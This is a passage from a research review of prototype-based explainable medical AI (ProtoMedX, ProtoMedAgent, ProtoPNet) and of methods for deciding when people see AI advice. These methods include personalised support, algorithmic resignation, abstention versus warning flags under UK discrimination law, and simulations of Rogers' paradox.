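They report the model's confidence as evidence that the explanations are useful. It averaged 85.3% when the model was right and 48.9% when it was wrong, which could help a doctor decide which cases to look at again. However, one of their examples doesn't fit the published voting rule. Three osteoporosis prototypes have shares of 52.3%, 28.1% and 11.0%, which add up to the stated confidence of 91.4%, but under the rule, three prototypes of the same class would give 100%. The missing 8.6% presumably went to prototypes that the doctor doesn't see.

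The model also flags unusual items in the patient's record, and these flags are easy to misread. Each flag's score measures how far the patient differs from the average osteoporosis patient. In the same example, steroid use scores 0.95 because it is rare in that group. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present it as a key risk factor that helps justify the diagnosis, but the score doesn't show that steroid use influenced the vote. The software calculates the flags after the vote, so this part of the explanation is post hoc.

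Dividing the weights by their total also means that a patient who resembles none of the prototypes can still get a confident diagnosis, as long as the three nearest ones agree. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (2024), for which one author had partial ELSA support. Their model learns a range of possible prototypes for each class and draws many samples from it, which lets it separate ambiguous inputs, which are close to two classes, from unfamiliar ones, which are far from all of them. On handwritten digits, it set aside the 3% of images that were least familiar. A conventional prototype model got 24% of those wrong, but only 0.5% of the rest. The method has only been shown to work on small, simple images such as digits and items of clothing.

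### From matches to written reports

Doctors need written reports, not just a list of similar patients with scores. A language model can turn the list into prose, but it tends to invent similarities that support the diagnosis. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *ProtoMedAgent*, also funded by ELSA, by using several cooperating language-model agents. They left ProtoMedX unchanged, so its diagnostic accuracy stayed the same by design.

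A vision-language model first describes each prototype's scan several times, and the system keeps the consistent statements. These go on a card with a simplified patient record. The system makes a similar card for each new patient and lists the findings that appear on both cards and those that appear on only one. One agent writes a report from these lists, and another checks its format, citations, values and logic. They repeat this until the report passes or they reach a set limit.

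On the same patients, 91.2% of the comparisons in the system's reports matched the lists, compared with 46.2% for a standard language model with access to the retrieved cases and 63.1% for one fine-tuned for the task. But Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored all three against these lists, which only their own system uses to write its reports. As they acknowledge, the measure also can't detect mistakes in the original description of the scan. They claim that the design mathematically rules out unsupported statements, but the proof covers only reports that pass a fully reliable check, and almost 9% of their system's comparisons failed to match.

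In one sample report, ProtoMedX classified a patient as having osteopenia but estimated her T-score at −0.8, which is in the normal range. The report mentions a "threshold-adjacent estimate" and then gives reasons for osteopenia, which reads like the kind of rationalisation the system is meant to prevent. A plain statement that the two outputs conflict would be more useful to a doctor.

The privacy limits reduce transparency, a conflict that ELSA anticipated in its agenda. The system releases a card only if at least five prototypes share the same general profile and differ enough in their sensitive details. This rule hid 22 of 54 cards, mostly those of patients with rare combinations of findings. The hidden prototypes still count in the diagnosis, so a report may omit the case that decided it. Even with these limits, a simulated attacker could pick out the right patient record 34.5% of the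 time, compared with 39.3% for the standard language model. The theoretical maximum of one in five applies only to an attacker with no outside knowledge.

### What a match leaves unexplained

The radiographer in the invented example could see that prototype A was closest, but not what made it close. The features are numbers from a neural network, and two scans with similar numbers may look different to a person. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Adrian Hoffmann and others that found this gap in ProtoPNet. Image compression too slight to matter to a person could change the model's matches.

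ProtoPNet's highlighted regions can also be wrong. Sacha and colleagues altered bird photographs only outside the box that ProtoPNet had marked as the matching part. The similarity score fell by 24% on average, and the model's accuracy dropped from 76% to 68%, so the box did not contain everything the model was using. When a user is told "this beak looks like that beak", the match may depend partly on the background.

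Sacha and colleagues reduced this fault by retraining the model with parts of the images covered and penalising it when the hidden surroundings affected the match. The drop in similarity shrank to under 2%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. Another prototype model, TesNet, had a drop of only 3% without special training. ProtoMedX avoids the problem by comparing whole scans, but this means it can't point to the damaged vertebra. COMiX can trace its features back to pixels exactly, but Sivaprasad and colleagues do not report this test.

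Opaque features are harder to fix. Schlinge and colleagues note that prototype models often rely on a pretrained black-box network to extract features, and ProtoMedX does too. Its network was trained on everyday photographs and stayed fixed while the rest of the model learned about bones. COMiX goes further, but its matrix changes with every image, so a user can see which pixels mattered in one image without learning a general rule that predicts which will matter in the next.

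### Asking people

Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 automatic measures for prototype models, which check, for example, whether prototypes stay stable when an image changes slightly and whether they focus on the object or its background. These measures can reveal a faulty explanation, but they can't establish that a person understands a good one. Whether an explanation is useful also depends on the reader and the task. A radiologist may learn a lot from a similar scan that means nothing to the patient, and an explanation that helps a developer find a bad prototype may take too long to use in a busy clinic. Any universal measure of interpretability would therefore probably have to include tests with people.

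In *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside ELSA, seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from two models for 20 heart traces (ECGs). The students accepted 91% of the prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis when the model had learned them from unlabelled traces, and 66% when the model had learned directly from labelled diagnoses. They also found the match between prototype and patient convincing more often with the unlabelled method (83% against 68%). However, the model trained on diagnoses was more accurate, so developers who choose a model for its accuracy may end up with worse explanations.

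The study was small and included only cases that both models had got right. It shows that people can find prototypes convincing, but an overseer also needs to know when to doubt the model. A convincing match might even make a wrong diagnosis harder to question. Schlinge and colleagues cite research in which users struggled to guess a model's prediction from its explanation, and they consider such models not yet reliable enough to assist decisions.

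None of the papers on COMiX, ProtoMedX and ProtoMedAgent reports a test with clinicians or lay users, although the bone-health papers have two co-authors at Lancaster's medical school. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call controlled user studies a critical next step. The most informative study would be an error-detection experiment of the kind Langer and colleagues describe, run with and without the prototypes.

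### Larger models

Prototype models can use large pretrained networks. When Sivaprasad and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet without adapting it to the new images, COMiX lost only one to four points of accuracy. Song and colleagues learned 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled heart traces and reused them for several diagnostic tasks, sometimes with as few as 256 labelled examples.

These are all classification tasks, with a fixed list of possible answers. A chatbot's reply can be almost any text, and the model produces it without using a small set of stored examples that a person could inspect or remove. ProtoMedAgent works around this by limiting what its language models may write about, but those models, including the one that checks the reports, are as opaque as before.

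## Deciding when a person should see AI advice

A hospital that buys an opaque classifier can decide when its doctors see the output and in what form, even though it can't make the classifier readable. Umang Bhatt, a lead author of the grand challenge's founding report, and Adrian Weller, of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, have worked with others on methods for making these decisions without changing the model.

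### Matching the help to the person

Radiologists looking at the same chest X-ray may need different help. One might do best with a model's prediction, another with a summary of the patient's records, and a third, who knows the condition well, with no help at all. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), partly funded by ELSA, presents an algorithm that learns which form of support suits each person in each case. The organisation using it lists the possible forms, which might include no help, a prediction with or without a confidence score or an explanation, the pooled opinion of other people, or an extra medical test. The person always makes the final decision.

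In the first version of the method, the algorithm weighed errors against the cost of support. For a case *x* and a form of support *A*, it calculated

λ · *r*(*x*, *A*) + (1 − λ) · *c*(*A*)

and chose the support with the lowest result. Here *r* is the person's estimated chance of making a mistake on such a case with that support, *c* is the cost of the support on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much errors matter compared with cost.

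Suppose a radiologist is wrong 30% of the time alone, 20% with a model's prediction (cost 0.1) and 5% after consulting a senior colleague (cost 0.9). With λ at 0.8, the results are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.22, so she sees the prediction because it has the lowest result. With λ at 0.9, they are 0.27, 0.19 and 0.135, so she consults the colleague. Bhatt and colleagues dropped the cost in the final version of the paper and minimised only errors.

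The difficulty is that nobody knows *r* for a new person. The algorithm therefore estimates it while she works:

1. A case arrives and the algorithm picks a form of support, at random to begin with.
2. The person decides, and the algorithm records whether she was right.
3. For the next case, it finds the most similar earlier cases and averages her errors under each form of support.
4. It usually picks the form with the lowest average, but occasionally picks at random so that it keeps testing the others.

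Websites also use this family of methods, known as contextual bandits, to choose which news stories to show visitors. Bhatt and colleagues tried a second version that predicts errors with a linear formula instead of similar cases, and it generally did worse.

The researchers tested the method on 80 people recruited online. Thirty of them sorted 100 small pictures of animals into five kinds. Every picture except the birds was distorted. A simulated AI model was right only about cats and deer, and pooled answers from earlier viewers helped only with horses and frogs. People using the similar-cases version made significantly fewer errors in their last ten pictures than people with any fixed form of support, or with a policy learned from a pilot group. But only five people used each version, and the researchers had designed the task so that no single form of support would be enough. The experiment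 shows that the algorithm can learn within 100 decisions which support helps with which pictures, but it doesn't show how often real work has such a pattern.

The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. They could be shown an answer from InstructGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The model was right about 90% of the time in three subjects, and the researchers deliberately limited its accuracy to 29% in mathematics. Personalised support beat working alone, but on average it was no better than showing everyone the model's answer every time. Most participants gained from the model on most questions, which left little to personalise, although the algorithm learned to let some people who were good at mathematics work without it. A current model would get nearly all these questions right, so personalising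 would help even less. Personalising helps more when the person knows something the model doesn't, as a doctor who has examined the patient may.

The algorithm also needs immediate feedback on whether each decision was right. That is possible in a training exercise, but a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. A loan officer therefore needs a rule for showing advice that doesn't require a record of her mistakes.

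### Rules set in advance

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes rules of this kind under the name "algorithmic resignation". An organisation decides in advance where people should rely on their own judgement instead of its AI systems, and builds that restriction into the software. The paper is short and reports no experiments. Bhatt and Sargeant credit the Turing Institute and the Monash Foundation for funding, not ELSA.

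The criteria for showing AI advice concern the system, the user and the setting. A system might withhold its advice when a case is unlike its training data or when its prediction is very uncertain. A junior doctor might get more help than a senior one, though an overconfident senior doctor might need prompting to look at the prediction. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for communicating with clients.

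Bhatt and Sargeant discuss a 2023 California verdict in which a jury found Tesla's driver-assistance system not at fault for a fatal crash because the company had told drivers to keep full control. Such an instruction may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't keep a driver attentive, whereas a restriction in the software takes effect before anyone makes the mistake.

Resignation has drawbacks, however. People in the same organisation may want different amounts of AI. For example, a manager who wants files cleared quickly has a reason to weaken a restriction that slows the work. Hospitals and insurers may also disagree, because a tool that improves diagnosis can lead to more tests for the insurer to pay for. Cutting off some staff may be too drastic or unfair, and for such cases Bhatt and Sargeant suggest a warning instead of a ban. They also expect resignation to save money and protect an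 organisation's reputation, but they don't measure either effect.

### Withholding advice or adding a warning

Uncertainty is the easiest of these criteria to automate, because many models already attach a probability to each prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that uncertainty is higher for some groups than for others. It compares selective abstention, which withholds the AI's output from the human decision-maker when the model is too uncertain, with selective friction, which shows the uncertain output with a warning (a yellow flag in this paper) or an extra step that slows the user down. ELSA partly funded the work, whose co-authors include Bhatt and Weller.

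Both methods need a measure of uncertainty, and Sargeant and colleagues use entropy. If the model gives an outcome the probability *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This entropy is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The organisation picks a threshold, and any prediction with entropy at or above it triggers the intervention.

Suppose a bank sets the threshold at 0.8 bits, which covers every probability between about 24% and 76%. It receives 1,000 applications from an ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority whose members tend to have shorter credit records. The numbers below are invented.

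| Predicted chance of repayment | Entropy (bits) | Prediction withheld? | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | No | 600 | 300 |
| 85% | 0.61 | No | 250 | 250 |
| 70% | 0.88 | Yes | 100 | 300 |
| 60% | 0.97 | Yes | 50 | 150 |

Under selective abstention, the loan officer works without the AI on 15% of majority applications and 45% of minority ones, although the threshold is the same for everyone. The model predicts that every applicant in the table will repay, so all the advice withheld from her is favourable. If she refuses one in five of the applicants she assesses alone in each group, she turns down 30 majority applicants and 90 minority applicants. If the predictions are accurate but she is no better than chance at telling who will repay, 20 of the 30 and 60 of the 90 would have repaid. If she is good at telling who will repay, the same rule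 could improve her decisions for both groups.

Part of the gap may also come from a fault in the model. If the 300 minority applicants with a score of 70% actually repay 85% of the time, correcting their scores would move them out of the range where advice is withheld. The officer would then lose the AI's help equally often for both groups. A bank should check for this fault before it chooses between withholding and warning.

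Sargeant and colleagues contribute an analysis of UK law, mainly the Equality Act 2010. EU discrimination law works in a similar way, but they do not analyse it in detail. They reason from two hypothetical cases, consumer credit and predictions of reoffending, and from earlier research that found that withholding uncertain predictions can widen differences in accuracy between groups. They ran no experiments and used no datasets.

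Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the Act allows almost no justification for it. An applicant could argue that the model's uncertainty stands in for her ethnicity. Her claim would probably fail, because courts have traditionally required an exact match between the stand-in and the characteristic, and in the invented example more than half of the minority applicants never reach the threshold.

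Indirect discrimination is easier to show. It arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The threshold is such a rule, and the gap between 15% and 45% would be her evidence. The disadvantage is a slower process that depends more on which officer handles the file. Accurate lending is a legitimate aim, but Sargeant and colleagues expect abstention to fail the proportionality test, because the bank could show the prediction with a flag and probably do less harm.

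They therefore consider friction legally preferable, though not automatically lawful. A flag would hurt the same group if officers treated it as a reason to refuse.

Assessment by a person may not be a disadvantage, since data-protection law treats human intervention as a safeguard. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the extra human review can help or harm a group, depending on the facts of each case. But the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can, and she has less information without the prediction. In the invented example, two-thirds of the withheld predictions would have been right.

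Friction also has weaknesses. When a prediction is flagged as uncertain but favours refusal, an officer may follow it despite the flag. She may reject an uncertain prediction that favours approval because of prejudice or because she distrusts uncertain advice. She may also overrule an unfavourable prediction for good reasons, such as knowing why a credit record is short. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in which a small group of decision-makers improved on the algorithm's recommendations, but most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage.

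Both methods can also encourage automation bias in the remaining cases. An officer who gets used to flags may take an unflagged prediction as permission to approve without reading the file. Sargeant and colleagues suggest that organisations make officers give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, and record the model's uncertainty alongside the decision. Auditors could then inspect these records, but every file would take more work.

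### Do people check more when they see uncertainty?

The practical case for friction depends on people thinking harder when they see a warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a study from outside ELSA, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether displays of uncertainty have this effect. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

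The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no display). The diagram made them check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. More detail about the model's uncertainty therefore made people rely on it more without making them more accurate.

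The bar is the closest of these displays to a yellow flag. It slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. People reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that the bar directed some of their checking to the answers that needed it. However, it didn't lead to more correct answers.

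This is only an indirect test of friction. A flag appears only on uncertain cases, and Sargeant and colleagues assume that officers are trained and the warnings are accurate. The participants had only a short tutorial, and the model was often confident when it was wrong. The displays also differed in both design and detail, so the diagram itself may have discouraged checking. The wording of a warning can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

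A bank could test the two methods on old applications whose outcomes it knows. It would randomly withhold uncertain predictions, flag them or show them without a flag, and compare the officers' mistakes for each group of applicants. Until someone does this, the legal argument for friction is stronger than the practical one.

### When everyone learns from the same AI

Even if each person gets the right help with each decision, the population may not end up better informed. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) studied this with computer simulations in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. They started from a puzzle Alan Rogers published in 1988. Copying what other people have learned takes less effort than learning alone, yet in Rogers' model it leaves the population no better off.

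The simulated world has 1,000 people and one best way to behave, which has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who know the best behaviour are more likely to survive (93% versus 85%). Someone who investigates alone incurs a small penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time. Someone who asks the AI incurs no penalty, but the AI's knowledge is only the average of what the population knew at the previous step. New people inherit the learning habits of the survivors.

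In the long run, the population scores 0.58 on the researchers' measure of how well it understands the world, with or without the AI. At first, asking the AI works better than investigating alone, so more people do it. Fewer people then investigate, and the AI's knowledge falls behind the changing world. This continues until asking the AI works no better than investigating alone, which returns the population to its original score. Making the AI easier to use relative to other ways of learning doesn't change this result.

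Collins and colleagues then made the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone, which is a form of algorithmic resignation. People relied on the AI much less, but the population's understanding stayed the same. Understanding improved when people looked at the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was bad. If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person's own investigation succeeds 63% of the time, both fail about 16% of the time, so the person succeeds about 84% of the time. This assumes that the person always recognises a bad answer, which overseers often can't do, as the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists showed.

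The result also changes if the AI can investigate the world itself instead of only averaging what people know. When it did this successfully and with few resources, the population's understanding rose substantially. When it often reached wrong conclusions, understanding fell unless people checked its answers. Current AI agents that run code and test their own results are closer to the AI that investigates than to the one that only averages. The original paradox is therefore a poor guide to how these agents will affect human knowledge, but people's ability to check them still matters.

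In a further simulation, each use of the AI made a person 10% less likely to succeed when investigating alone. After ten uses, her chance of success would fall from 63% to about 22%. The population then ended up with a poorer understanding than when people could check the AI's answers without losing skill. Most of this loss was avoided if people could also learn from each other, even when that took more effort, because they gradually used the AI less. The 10% is an assumption, and the simulated society has no universities or other institutions that pay some people to investigate on everyone's behalf.

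Loss of skill would also affect personalised support. An algorithm that minimises today's errors doesn't account for the value of practice. If a radiologist gets worse at reading scans alone, the algorithm records more unaided mistakes and shows her the AI's prediction more often, so she practises even less. A hospital could break this cycle by having doctors read some non-urgent scans before the prediction appears, and by tracking how accurate they are without it. Those scans would take longer to read, but the practice would help doctors keep the skill to tell when the AI is wrong.
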